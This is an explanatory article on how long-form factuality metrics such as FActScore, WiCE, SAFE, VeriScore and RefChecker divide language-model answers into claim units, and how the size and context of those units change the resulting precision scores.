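# Granularity of claim units in long-form factuality scoring

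## What is a claim unit, and what is it for?

A claim unit is the piece of text that receives one verdict when a person or a program scores a long answer for factual accuracy. It can be a whole sentence, a claim rewritten to make sense alone, or the smallest statement that a splitter can produce. Researchers use claim units mainly to evaluate large language models. The usual score is the share of units that trusted evidence supports, so it depends on how the evaluator divides the text as well as on how much of it is correct.

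A single "true" or "false" for a whole answer would tell a reader very little, though it would avoid splitting the answer into claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and had annotators check the results against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies held about 35 separate facts each, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them. At that rate, a strict verdict would be "false" for nearly every biography, whether it had one wrong date or was invented from start to finish. The paper illustrates this with two biographies, one with 66.7% of its facts supported and one with 10.0%, which would both score zero under a rule that demands complete accuracy. Scoring each sentence separately solves only part of the problem, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

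### Splitting and checking

The common alternative is called decompose-then-verify. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes its usual form. A language model, the decomposer, splits each sentence of the answer into subclaims. A retrieval module searches a collection of texts for each subclaim and returns a few passages. A verifier, usually another language model, checks the subclaim against those passages and labels it "supported" or "not supported". The last step combines the labels into a judgment on the whole answer.

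The automatic version of FActScore, the metric that Min and colleagues built, uses InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to split a biography's sentences into facts. A retriever then picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia page. The verifier model receives the passages, the fact and the question "True or False?", and the program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. The main reason for automating the process is that human checking cost about $4 per biography.

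Splitting has uses besides partial credit. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues point out in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) that splitting shows which part of a sentence departs from the evidence and makes the relevant passage easier to find. The procedure has also spread beyond biographies. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a model extracts claims and citations from investment reports, a model with web access checks each claim, and the verdicts together give a factuality rate for the report.

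The knowledge source is the collection of texts that the verifier consults, such as Wikipedia, the open web or the documents that a report cites. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) sends web search queries for each fact, according to the summary in *ElementCheck* (2026). "Supported" always means supported by that source. Wanner and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes's address, which a verifier may rightly accept if the source is the fiction, although no such man lived in Baker Street. A claim can also be true without being supported by the source. Min and colleagues took 30 facts about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support and found support for three of them elsewhere on the web. Some evaluators, such as *DeepFact* (2026), which deals with long research reports, label both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". A low score can therefore reflect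 missing evidence as well as false statements.

The verifier judges, roughly, whether a passage entails a unit, meaning that the unit must be true if the passage is. A sentence can also entail the units cut from it, and one unit can entail another. For example, "Harry was born in London" entails "Harry was born". This kind of overlap affects the score.

### The FActScore formula

Min and colleagues define an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. For an answer $y$, let $\mathcal{A}_y$ be the list of its atomic facts and $\mathcal{C}$ the knowledge source. The factual precision of the answer is

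$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}].$$

The bracket equals 1 for a supported unit and 0 otherwise, so $f(y)$ is the fraction of units that are supported. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it doesn't refuse.

A factuality score depends on which facts are counted, as well as on how large each one is. Annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant to the prompt and skip checking it. For ChatGPT, the labels were 50.0% supported, 27.5% unsupported and 8.3% irrelevant, with refusals making up the rest. These figures give the published score of 58.3% only if irrelevant facts are included in the denominator, so an irrelevant fact lowers the score as much as an unsupported one.

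Precision concerns only what an answer states. FActScore leaves out recall, which is the share of what the answer should have stated that it does state. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that gets its details right but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Measuring recall requires some idea of how much an answer should contain. *Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) fixes that number in advance, dividing the count of truthful facts by 128 and combining the result with precision in a single score, F1@128. This score still depends on the choice of unit, because cutting the same true sentence into more pieces raises the count of truthful facts.

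The formula rests on assumptions that Min and colleagues spell out:

1. Whether the source supports a fact is undebatable.
2. Every fact has the same importance.
3. The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these fit the assumptions reasonably well, and they warn against using the score where facts are nuanced or debatable.

The assumption that support is undebatable holds fairly well when annotators are given the units. Two annotators independently labelled a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of the facts for the three systems. About 70% of their disagreements were real matters of interpretation, such as whether Chadwick Boseman "was a producer" when he had produced one music video. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, two people judged whether the cited source supported each of 100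 claims and reached a kappa of 0.80 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). Because the annotators received the units ready-made, these figures do not show whether people would agree on how to divide the text.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of facts in English Wikipedia contradict another statement there. Evidence elsewhere in Wikipedia also contradicted 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset. Errors of that size are probably tolerable when the systems being compared are 13 to 16 points apart, as the three in the biography study were, but they would matter more if the scores were closer.

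Because every unit is assumed to have equal weight, the score depends on the size of the units. A sentence that yields five units counts five times as much as a sentence that yields one, however important its content is.

### One sentence, three scores

Take the sentence "Harry was born in London in 1980", and suppose that the knowledge source confirms London but gives another year. An evaluator could cut it in at least these ways:

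| Claim units | Supported | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| "Harry was born in London in 1980" | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| "Harry was born in London"; "Harry was born in 1980" | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| "Harry was born"; "Harry was born in London"; "Harry was born in 1980" | 2 of 3 | 2/3 |

The sentence, the evidence and the mistake are the same in every row, and no verifier has made an error. How the sentence is split affects its score only when something in it is wrong, so if the year had been right, every row would give 1. If London were wrong as well, the rows would give 0, 0 and 1/3, because "Harry was born" is true whatever the place and year. More generally, if $k$ of $n$ units have support and a splitter adds $t$ units that are certain to be true, precision becomes $(k+t)/(n+t)$, which exceeds $k/n$ whenever the answer contains at least one error.

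The zero is defensible because the writer asserted the whole sentence, the sentence as a whole is false, and someone who copies it into a form will enter the wrong date of birth. The argument for partial credit is that the writer knew something, and a zero treats this sentence like one with nothing right in it. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) make that complaint in *TriQua* about a statement of France's population in a given year. If only the year is wrong, the entire claim scores 0, which they consider unfair to the correct part. They instead score the core statement and each qualifier, such as a time or a place, as separate units.

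"Harry was born" is harder to defend as a unit, since it is true of every real person. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) treat statements of this kind ("String exists", about a book) as partly tautological and place them below the level of an atomic fact. Wanner and colleagues also do not count existence as a property. Yet the sentence does entail that Harry was born, so a splitter instructed to list everything the sentence conveys is not wrong to include it. Similar overlap occurs in claims about other subjects. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a chain of statements about the astronaut Michael Collins, from "Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" down to "a pilot", in which each statement entails the next. A splitter that returns the whole chain counts his being a pilot four times.

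The trouble comes more from averaging the verdicts than from splitting the sentence. To label an original claim, Lu and colleagues instead count it as true if and only if all its subclaims are true. Under that rule, the Harry sentence is false in every row of the table. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) labels a Wikipedia sentence as supported if all its subclaims are, not supported if none has any support, and partially supported otherwise. With the two-way split, Harry's sentence would be partially supported. Min and colleagues considered a partial support label for FActScore but decided against it because annotators may differ over what partial support means. Their fraction avoids that judgment but still requires a decision about what to count.

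### Grain and dependence on context

The rows of the table differ in grain, the amount of information in one unit. Lu and colleagues measure grain by atomicity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of pieces of information in the unit, so a higher value means a coarser grain. The full Harry sentence contains two pieces and has atomicity 1, while "Harry was born in 1980" contains one and has atomicity 0. They assign −1 to partly trivial statements, which would include "Harry was born".

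A different property is how much of the surrounding text a reader or verifier needs in order to understand the unit. "He was born in 1980" is as fine as a useful unit gets, and nobody can check it without knowing who "he" is. Replacing the pronoun with "Harry" may not be enough either, because there are many Harrys. Decontextualization is the rewriting of a unit so that its meaning no longer depends on the text around it. Suppose that the answer is about a cellist named Harry Marsh. The two properties then give four combinations:

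| Unit | Example | Grain | Needs context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence as written | "He was born in London in 1980." | Coarse | Yes |
| Sentence made standalone | "The cellist Harry Marsh was born in London in 1980." | Coarse | No |
| Atomic fact, merely cut out | "He was born in 1980." | Fine | Yes |
| Molecular fact | "The cellist Harry Marsh was born in 1980." | Fine | No |

The term "molecular fact" comes from Gunjal and Durrett's *Molecular Facts* (2024) and means an atomic fact with just enough context added to stand alone. The term concerns context, although the chemical metaphor misleadingly suggests a size between an atom and a sentence. "Atomic" specifies a claim's size but not how much context it includes. Some atomic facts in the FActScore data name their subject in full and others begin with "She". Size and context are separate questions in Gunjal and Durrett's own example,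 a sentence saying that "she" won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. An evaluator may leave it whole or split it into three facts about the medal, the venue and the date, but either way must establish which Ann Jansson "she" is.

A splitter can also report an answer accurately but produce claims that don't make sense on their own. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people inspected 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. One misstated the answer it came from. Another 13 reported the answer accurately but made no sense without the surrounding text, although the prompt had asked for standalone claims.

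In practice the two properties conflict. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) describe a tension between independence and simplicity, in which facts that stand alone tend to be long, while short ones have hidden dependencies on other facts. The word "cellist" in the table identifies Harry Marsh, but the verifier must also confirm it. If he is in fact a violinist, a strict verifier will reject the unit even though its birth year is correct. Gunjal and Durrett therefore ask for the addition that the largest number of relevant documents would support. For Ann Jansson, that means "Swedish footballer" rather than her exact date of birth, which few articles about her would mention.

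## How do the main methods split a text?

Most methods split text with a prompt, though sentence-level scoring doesn't need one. The prompt consists of an instruction, some worked examples and the passage to divide. In the prompts for FActScore and WiCE, the instruction is one line long and sets no size for a fact, so the model has to infer the size from the examples. The prompts also differ in how much surrounding text they include, and a model given only one sentence cannot replace "he" with a name.

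### Whole sentences

A sentence-level evaluator splits the answer into sentences and gives each one a single verdict. This scores the whole answer, but the evaluator needs a rule for sentences that are only partly right, which make up 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies.

Some evaluators call a sentence supported only if the evidence backs every part of it. Others add an intermediate label. Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *REFCHECKER*, describe scoring sentences with SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method for detecting invented content. They gave an accurate sentence 0, a minor inaccuracy 0.5 and a major one 1, then averaged the scores over the answer. An intermediate label doesn't show exactly how much of a sentence is wrong. For example, a plain "partial support" label applies equally to a sentence with one error in five facts and a sentence with four errors in five.

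WiCE gives some evidence on whether annotators can agree about partial support, which Min and colleagues doubted. Kamoi and colleagues required annotators who did not find a subclaim fully supported to highlight the words that lacked support. The subclaim counted as not supported if they highlighted every word, and as partially supported otherwise. Agreement on the three labels reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62 in the development set (alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance). Kamoi and colleagues call this reasonable, but they also discarded 12.5% of the development sentences because the annotators had not settled on a label for one of the subclaims. The label is therefore usable if some of the data is discarded. Whole sentences would probably have been harder to label than subclaims.

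### Facts drafted by a model

In FActScore, a program splits the biography into sentences and sends each one separately to InstructGPT with the instruction "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts". The prompt puts eight worked examples before the sentence. Each example splits one sentence, and together they list 52 facts, from three for a sentence about a romantic comedy series to ten for one about a music producer.

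Many of these facts are not independent. The list for one example sentence, about the astronaut Michael Collins, starts with "Collins became an astronaut" and adds a few words at a time until it reaches "Collins became one of the third group of astronauts selected by NASA in 1963". The last statement entails all the earlier ones. Another example lists each of a football player's four teams twice, once with the phrase "during his professional career" and once without it. A model that imitates these lists will produce overlapping units, despite the word "independent".

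The examples also include an opinion ("He is successful") and side facts about other people ("Willie Nelson is an artist", from the sentence about the producer). At least one item misreports its sentence by dropping "back-up" from Collins's role as back-up Command Module Pilot for the Gemini 7 mission.

FActScore's splitter produces a list of short sentences that often keep their pronouns. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example "His notable film credits include The Game", from a biography of Lanny Flaherty. The pronouns cause few problems within FActScore because its automatic version checks every fact against a single Wikipedia article chosen in advance, which makes it clear who "his" refers to. The splitter does not deliberately leave anything out, including opinions and trivial statements.

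For the human evaluation, annotators revised the model's draft before other annotators checked the facts. They split the model's facts in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so they found the draft too fine about twice as often as they found it too coarse. The biographies then had these average sizes (the last column is the ratio of the two before it):

| System | Sentences per biography | Facts per biography | Facts per sentence |
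|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 6.2 | 26.3 | 4.2 |
| ChatGPT | 7.9 | 34.7 | 4.4 |
| PerplexityAI | 9.8 | 40.8 | 4.2 |

The number of facts per sentence hardly varies, so PerplexityAI's higher fact count comes almost entirely from writing more sentences.

The automatic version of FActScore skips the revision because Min and colleagues judged the model's drafts to be close to what people produce. In a later run on biographies of 500 other people, the unrevised drafts averaged 27.7 facts for InstructGPT and 37.0 for ChatGPT, slightly more than in the revised data. Annotators merging facts more often than they split them would explain the difference, but the comparison is loose because the two sets of biographies describe different people.

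One annotated sentence shows how these units affect a score. It says that Ylona Garcia appeared in three named television shows, but Wikipedia supported only one of the appearances. The sentence was split into eight facts. Four were supported: that she had appeared in various TV shows, that she had appeared in one called ASAP, that ASAP is a TV show, and what its letters stand for. Her appearances in the other two shows were unsupported. The annotators marked the remaining two facts, that those other programmes are TV shows, as irrelevant because they depended on the unsupported appearances. Precision for the sentence is therefore 4/8, whereas counting only the three named appearances would give 1/3.

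Human and automatic scoring can also treat the same overlapping units differently. Min and colleagues told their annotators to judge what each fact adds to the others. Suppose an answer claims that a man won a Grammy in 2013 when he really won an Academy Award that year. The annotator should reject "He won the Grammy Award" but accept "He won the Grammy Award in 2013", because the longer statement adds only the year, which is correct. An automatic verifier checks each fact separately and would presumably reject both. The human rule removes much of the double counting that overlapping facts cause, but automatic scoring has no equivalent rule.

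Claim-Split, the splitter for WiCE, has a similar design. Kamoi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 one Wikipedia sentence at a time, with the instruction "Segment the following sentence into individual facts" and six worked examples. They chose examples in which the subclaims together cover everything in the sentence. The finished dataset contains 5,377 subclaims from 1,967 sentences. Kamoi and colleagues report an average of 3.0 subclaims per sentence, although those totals give 2.7.

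These units are larger than FActScore's, at least in the published examples, where dates and places tend to stay with their event. For example, "In 2009 he was appointed deputy director of the PECOS center" is one subclaim. The lower count per sentence is weaker evidence of coarser splitting than it seems, because Kamoi and colleagues removed every sentence that Claim-Split had left whole or cut into more than six subclaims. This removed 19.1% of the development examples that had passed the earlier filters. The removed sentences with more than six subclaims were often lists of examples, and FActScore keeps such sentences.

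They also had crowd workers check the splits of 700 sentences. The subclaims covered all the information in 92.3% of the sentences, and 97.7% of the subclaims correctly presented part of their sentence. The researchers corrected by hand the 8.6% of sentences that had either kind of error.

Most of the 30 errors examined were omissions, such as a missing clause or a dropped bracket. In 13.3% of the errors, Claim-Split had split the text too finely. For example, it divided a sentence saying that Elisabeth Murdoch set up the company Shine Limited after she quit the broadcaster BSkyB into one subclaim about the founding and another about her departure. Neither subclaim included the word "after", so both could be true even if she founded the company before she quit.

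The quality check is good evidence that Claim-Split loses little information, but it isn't evidence that the units are the right size. A splitter would pass both tests perfectly if it returned every sentence uncut, or if it returned each fact three times in slightly different words.

Claim-Split doesn't reliably remove pronouns either, as the PECOS example shows. The annotators saw the preceding text alongside the subclaims. When Kamoi and colleagues applied the splitter to other datasets, they replaced the instruction with one asking for "decontextualized sentences" that keep all the information and change the wording as little as possible. The new instruction also allowed the model to return a sentence whole if it could not be split.

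### Claims written for a web search

"His notable film credits include The Game" makes a poor search query. An evaluator that checks claims against the open web therefore needs units that name their subject. SAFE, the search-based evaluator, gets them by adding two steps to FActScore's splitter, as Song and colleagues describe it:

1. A model drafts facts from each sentence, using FActScore's prompt with a short description of the task in front.
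2. A model rewrites each fact separately to replace vague references such as pronouns.
3. A model decides whether each fact is relevant enough to the question to be worth checking.

The rewriting changes how much context a unit needs but not its granularity. SAFE therefore inherits the overlaps in FActScore's prompt. From one passage about Longwood House, it extracted four claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Annotators also complained about trivial claims, such as "3.2 is a number".

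SAFE leaves content out only at its relevance check. Its developers justify the check with an answer about the Eiffel Tower that digresses to the Nile. Song and colleagues applied SAFE's extraction procedure to five texts, and the check removed 11% of 211 claims. They judged 58% of the removed claims to be relevant, including the construction dates of an Italian castle in an answer about how castles looked inside. The others were tautologies or not claims. The sample is small, at about 23 removed claims, and Song and colleagues were proposing a competing method. Still, a mistake at this step directly affects precision, because a removed claim is not counted in the denominator.

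VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, extracts, rewrites and filters claims in a single step. Its unit is the "verifiable claim". Such claims "describe a single *event* or *state* with all necessary modifiers", such as a time, a place or a relative clause. Song and colleagues chose this unit over the smallest possible facts because some assertions lose their meaning when cut. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." is one claim because it describes one event. VeriScore applies the strict sentence-level rule to these smaller pieces of text, so this claim counts as supported only if the evidence supports the founding, the year and the place.

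The model extracts claims from one marked sentence at a time, using a sliding window over the text. The window contains the marked sentence, up to three sentences before it and one after it. The neighbouring sentences let the model replace pronouns and phrases like "the victory" with names. If the text answers a question, the window also includes the question. For other texts, it includes the first sentence of the marked sentence's paragraph if that paragraph is longer than five sentences.

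The instruction is much longer than FActScore's. It excludes stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, advice and instructions, and limits each claim to one sentence with at most one embedded clause. It comes with 10 worked examples for answers to questions and 13 for other texts. If the marked sentence contains nothing checkable, the model writes "No verifiable claim."

The worked examples show that how finely a sentence is split depends on the kind of information it contains. A sentence about the large, starchy, sweet-tasting, tuberous roots of the sweet potato becomes five claims, one for each adjective and one for the use of the roots as a vegetable. A much longer sentence about the basketball player Kevin Garnett becomes one claim, which reports something he said, because the rest is speculation about what might have been. A sentence about a family quarrel over cake samples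 yields no claims. Modifiers of time and place stay attached to their event, while adjectives in a list become separate claims. The prompt's wording also encourages both longer and shorter claims. It requires "necessary time and location information", but it also asks for as many fine-grained facts as possible, and its last line calls them "atomic".

Overall, these rules produce fewer units. Song and colleagues report 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence for biographies by GPT-4, about half the number in FActScore's annotated biographies. Different systems wrote the two sets of biographies, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. The ratio also varies with the type of text, from 2.31 for continuations of non-fiction books to 0.03 for short stories.

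The units can also be longer. A sample of 200 FActScore claims averaged seven words, while 200 VeriScore claims from answers to questions on a forum for simple explanations averaged 12. Subject matter explains some of the difference. One extracted claim is that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Checking the victory and the reputation separately would not show that the victory had this effect. Song and colleagues admit that they cannot tell whether the claim describes a single state or an event and two states, and they call their definition a working one.

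Three annotators compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE had extracted from 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgments. This result concerns filtering more than claim size. The annotators had to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which VeriScore's prompt is designed to produce, and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. The annotators did mention overlapping claims as one of SAFE's faults, but they were not asked which size of unit they preferred.

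Two models can also apply the same rule differently. To make VeriScore cheaper, Song and colleagues trained Mistral, a small open model, on claims that GPT-4 had extracted. Its output exactly matched GPT-4's in only 43.7% of 300 test cases. Many of the mismatches were only differences in word order, but Mistral occasionally combined information that GPT-4 had split into separate claims.

That matters because evaluators reuse a method's definition of a claim with a different model. *VeriFastScore* (2025) aims to speed up VeriScore and keeps its definition of a claim. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric and runs it on GPT-5. VeriScores from 2024 and 2026 can therefore be based on different units, even for the same answer.

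### Triples

All of these methods leave the model to decide where to break a sentence. Wanner and colleagues looked for a firmer basis for splitting in logical atomism, a philosophical theory. Hu and colleagues argue that short natural-language claims are hard to define by their structure, which also makes it hard to write good examples for a prompt. Their system, RefChecker, instead requires every claim to be a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, as in (Harry, born in, London). The format comes from knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things.

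The extractor takes the answer and returns a list of triples. When Hu and colleagues used a general model such as GPT-4 or Claude 2 as the extractor, they gave it two worked examples. A checker then compares each triple with a reference text and labels it as entailed, contradicted or neutral, where "neutral" means that the reference neither supports nor contradicts it. Unlike FActScore and VeriScore, RefChecker separates false claims from claims that merely lack evidence.

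A triple has only three places, so it often has no room for a date, a condition or a reason. Hu and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. An extractor can sometimes get around this with another triple, such as (Harry, born in, 1980), which is unambiguous because people are born only once. But a presidency can start, end and start again, so its dates have to stay connected to the office. TriQua therefore adds qualifiers to the triple.

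Hu and colleagues also say that triples, unlike short sentences, cover facts that do not overlap. The format makes overlap less likely but doesn't prevent it. For example, (Collins, was, pilot) and (Collins, was, Command Module Pilot) are both well-formed triples, and the second entails the first.

A human check of 30 samples produced results much like those for Claim-Split. With GPT-4 as the extractor, 98.2% of the triples were faithful to the answer, and they captured 92.2% of its claims. The figures for Claude 2 were 97.4% and 94.5%. Weaker models missed much more. In a larger automatic evaluation, Mistral captured only 68.2% of the claims with just the two examples, and 84.8% after further training. A claim that the extractor misses never reaches the checker, so without the further training, almost a third of the claims did not affect the score.

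### One sentence under each rule

Suppose an answer about the cellist Harry Marsh contains the sentence "He is a cellist who was born in London in 1980 and founded the Elm Quartet in Leeds in 2004." The splits below are handmade illustrations based on each method's instruction and published examples. A model could split the sentence differently.

| Method | Claim units | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level scoring | The sentence as written | 1 |
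| FActScore | He is a cellist; He was born in London; He was born in London in 1980; He founded the Elm Quartet; He founded the Elm Quartet in Leeds; He founded the Elm Quartet in Leeds in 2004 | 6 |
| Claim-Split (WiCE) | He is a cellist; He was born in London in 1980; He founded the Elm Quartet in Leeds in 2004 | 3 |
| SAFE | FActScore's six units, with "Harry Marsh" in place of "He" | 6 |
| VeriScore | Claim-Split's three units, with "Harry Marsh" in place of "He" | 3 |
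| RefChecker | (Harry Marsh, is, cellist); (Harry Marsh, born in, London); (Harry Marsh, born in, 1980); (Harry Marsh, founded, Elm Quartet); (Elm Quartet, founded in, Leeds); (Elm Quartet, founded in, 2004) | 6 |

FActScore and RefChecker both produce six units, but a mistake affects their scores differently. If someone else founded the quartet in Leeds in 2004, an automatic verifier should reject three of FActScore's units and only one of RefChecker's triples. Precision would be 3/6 under FActScore and 5/6 under RefChecker.

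## Why is there no agreed definition of an atomic fact?

An atomic fact should convey one piece of information, but researchers have no agreed way to count pieces of information. Schmidt and colleagues trace the idea to the summary content units of the Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004 for grading summaries. Annotators compare several human-written summaries of the same text and look for shared content. A unit can be as small as a modifier or as large as a clause, and its weight is the number of summaries that contain it.

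Comparing summaries gives annotators a reason to stop splitting. If three summaries mention a flood in Leeds and only two give the year, the year becomes a separate unit. If all three give the year, annotators don't need to separate it from the flood. A factuality evaluator usually has only one answer to divide, so it lacks this guide to how large a unit should be.

Defining an atomic fact as "one piece of information" does not settle how to count facts. Schmidt and colleagues ask how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall". The obvious answer is two, but someone who lists "the dog was tall" and "the dog was very tall" separately will count three, and someone who also lists that the animal was a dog will count four. All three people can claim that each item on their list is one piece of information.

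### Properties and relations

Wanner and colleagues made the most principled attempt to define how large an atomic fact is, starting from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism. In this theory, an atomic fact consists of an individual having a property or of individuals standing in a relation, and all other facts are built from atomic facts. Russell's facts are conditions in the world that make statements true or false. He called the statements that correspond to atomic facts "atomic propositions", but evaluators of language models call the statements themselves "atomic facts".

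The other ingredient is event semantics, which goes back to a 1967 paper by Donald Davidson. It treats an action as a thing that a sentence can describe, much like a person or a place. In the later, "neo-Davidsonian" version, each participant and each circumstance gets its own short predicate. "Harry Marsh founded the Elm Quartet in Leeds in 2004" becomes

$$\exists e\,[\text{Founding}(e) \wedge \text{Agent}(e, \text{Marsh}) \wedge \text{Theme}(e, \text{Quartet}) \wedge \text{Place}(e, \text{Leeds}) \wedge \text{Time}(e, 2004)].$$

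In words, there was an event $e$ that was a founding, Marsh carried it out, the quartet was the thing founded, it happened in Leeds, and it happened in 2004. No predicate involves more than two things. Wanner and colleagues count events as individuals, so their rule is that each unit states one property of an individual or one relation between two individuals.

They applied the rule by hand to the 21 example sentences that Min and colleagues had written for FActScore. "Song Kang-ho was born in Gongju, South Korea in 1967" became five units: he was born, his birth occurred in Gongju, it occurred in South Korea, it occurred in 1967, and Gongju is in South Korea. To split a new sentence, a language model receives seven fixed examples from this set, an eighth chosen for its similarity to the sentence, and the instruction "Please decompose the following sentence into individual facts". As in FActScore,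 only the examples show how large a unit should be. A more specific instruction might make little difference, since Wanner and colleagues found that two prompts with different instructions but the same examples split a sentence about the mathematician John Nash identically.

The rule does not prevent overlap. Ludwig Wittgenstein had a similar theory, in which the most basic statements were independent of one another. Statements about colour did not fit, because a spot that is red all over cannot also be green, and he later abandoned the theory partly for this reason. Wanner and colleagues do not require independence, only that each unit be a claim made in the original sentence. Their hand-made splits can therefore include both "He acted in a film" and "He acted in The Moon is the Sun's Dream", which are two of the 14 units they draw from one sentence about an actor's debut and early roles.

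The rule also leaves open what a sentence claims. One hand-made unit states that Michael Collins was born before he took part in the Apollo 11 mission. This follows from the dates in the sentence, but few readers would say the writer claimed it. If the order of two events is a fact, a sentence with $n$ dated events supports $n(n-1)/2$ such facts, and the hand-made splits include only some of them. For a musician who began his career in the 1950s, they include the fact that his albums came after the start of his career, but not the fact that his 1999 greatest hits collection did.

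Wanner and colleagues leave out claims that a person existed, because a reader can't tell from a sentence's wording whether it describes a real detective, like Allan Pinkerton, or a fictional one, like Sherlock Holmes. Yet they include "Song Kang-ho was born" and "He has a career", which are almost as uninformative.

### Where the rule runs into trouble

The rule works best on lists. Wanner and colleagues examined a sentence saying that Alfred Hitchcock's films "captivate and inspire audiences and filmmakers". They split it by hand into four units, one for each pairing of a verb with a group of people, and each unit could be true or false independently of the others.

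The method works less well when the joined items belong together. Another of the 21 sentences states that an actor named Bateman "has written and directed two short films". The hand-made split turns this into four units: he has written short films, he has written two, he has directed short films, and he has directed two. All four would be true of someone who wrote two films and directed two different ones. A further unit mentions "the two short films", but no unit states that he wrote and directed the same pair.

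Events raise the same problem. In the formula above, the variable $e$ ties the place and the date to a single founding, and splitting the predicates into separate sentences removes that tie. Suppose an answer states that Marsh performed in Leeds in 2004 and in York in 2006, when he actually performed in York in 2004 and in Leeds in 2006. "Marsh performed in Leeds", "Marsh performed in York", "Marsh performed in 2004" and "Marsh performed in 2006" are all true, so the answer would score 4/4 even though both dates are wrong. The split loses information because $\exists e\,P(e) \wedge \exists e\,Q(e)$ is weaker than $\exists e\,[P(e) \wedge Q(e)]$.

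Wanner and colleagues often avoid this problem by naming the event inside the unit, as in "His graduation from the United States Military Academy occurred in 1952". Doing the same here would give "Marsh's performance in Leeds took place in 2004", which is false, as it should be. But this unit contains a performer, a place and a year, so it relates two individuals only if "Marsh's performance in Leeds" counts as one. The rule sets no limit on how much information such a description can hold.

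Dates and other quantities show how much the rule leaves to judgment. The hand-made split divides Collins's date of birth into three units: he was born in October, on the 31st day of a month, and in 1930. An answer of October 30, 1930 would therefore get two of the three right. "The late 1950s" stays whole, although it could be divided into a decade and a part of that decade. Superlatives are even harder to split, because they compare one thing with all the others of its kind. According to one sentence, *The Host* became the highest-grossing film in Korean history "at the time". The hand-made unit keeps the comparison whole but drops "at the time", so a verifier might check the claim against today's record.

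None of the 21 sentences contains a negation or a conditional, so an evaluator has to extend the rule to both. Negation can make a split invalid. "Marsh was not born in London in 1980" rules out a combination of place and year. The sentence is true if he was born outside London or in another year, so the writer has not claimed either one in particular. An evaluator must therefore leave the sentence whole, although the positive version splits easily. By contrast, "Marsh was born in neither London nor Leeds" splits into two negative claims.

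A conditional also has to stay whole. Someone who writes "If the applicant is under 18, a parent must sign the form" is not claiming that the applicant is under 18 or that a parent must sign. Calling the conditional a relation between an age and a duty would make the two "individuals" entire clauses, and a longer condition would produce a longer unit. This matters outside biographies. In Schmidt and colleagues' work with German administrative documents, conditionals and conjunctions were among the structures that annotators divided differently.

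Causal claims fit the rule better, because a cause and its effect are two events. "The Elm Quartet disbanded because Marsh moved to York" gives three units: the quartet disbanded, Marsh moved to York, and his move caused the quartet to disband. The last unit must describe both events and is true only if both happened. If Marsh never moved, an automatic verifier should reject two of the three units for what is arguably one mistake. Leaving out the two simple units would remove the double counting, but the remaining unit would contain three claims.

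Schmidt and colleagues consider logical atomism and event semantics infeasible because language is ambiguous and the annotation takes too much work. The splits by Wanner and colleagues give some support to both complaints. Their own split of the Hitchcock sentence has 15 units, whereas the model that imitates their examples produced eight and did not split the date of his death. One of the hand-made units gives 2009 as the release year of the film *Parasite*, although the sentence gives 2019. The rule is still better than "one piece of information" because it at least requires annotators to separate "suspenseful" from "thrilling". It is most useful for the plain biographical sentences that Wanner and colleagues tested it on.

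### Four requirements in one definition

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, also start from Russell. They define an atomic claim as a minimal, indivisible fact that describes a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. They then add four requirements:

- **Indivisibility:** nobody can break the claim into simpler claims without losing meaning.
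- **Semantic integrity:** the claim contains enough information to avoid any inconsistency or ambiguity with the original.
- **Verifiability:** the claim is worth checking, which excludes common knowledge and subjective opinions.
- **Context independence:** a reader can judge whether the claim is true without the surrounding text.

Each requirement is sensible alone, but they can conflict. "The cellist Harry Marsh was born in 1980" satisfies context independence because "cellist" identifies him. It may fail indivisibility, since it can be split into "Harry Marsh is a cellist" and "Harry Marsh was born in 1980". Whether the split loses meaning depends on why "cellist" is there. An annotator who reads the word as information will split the claim, but one who reads it as part of the man's name will not.

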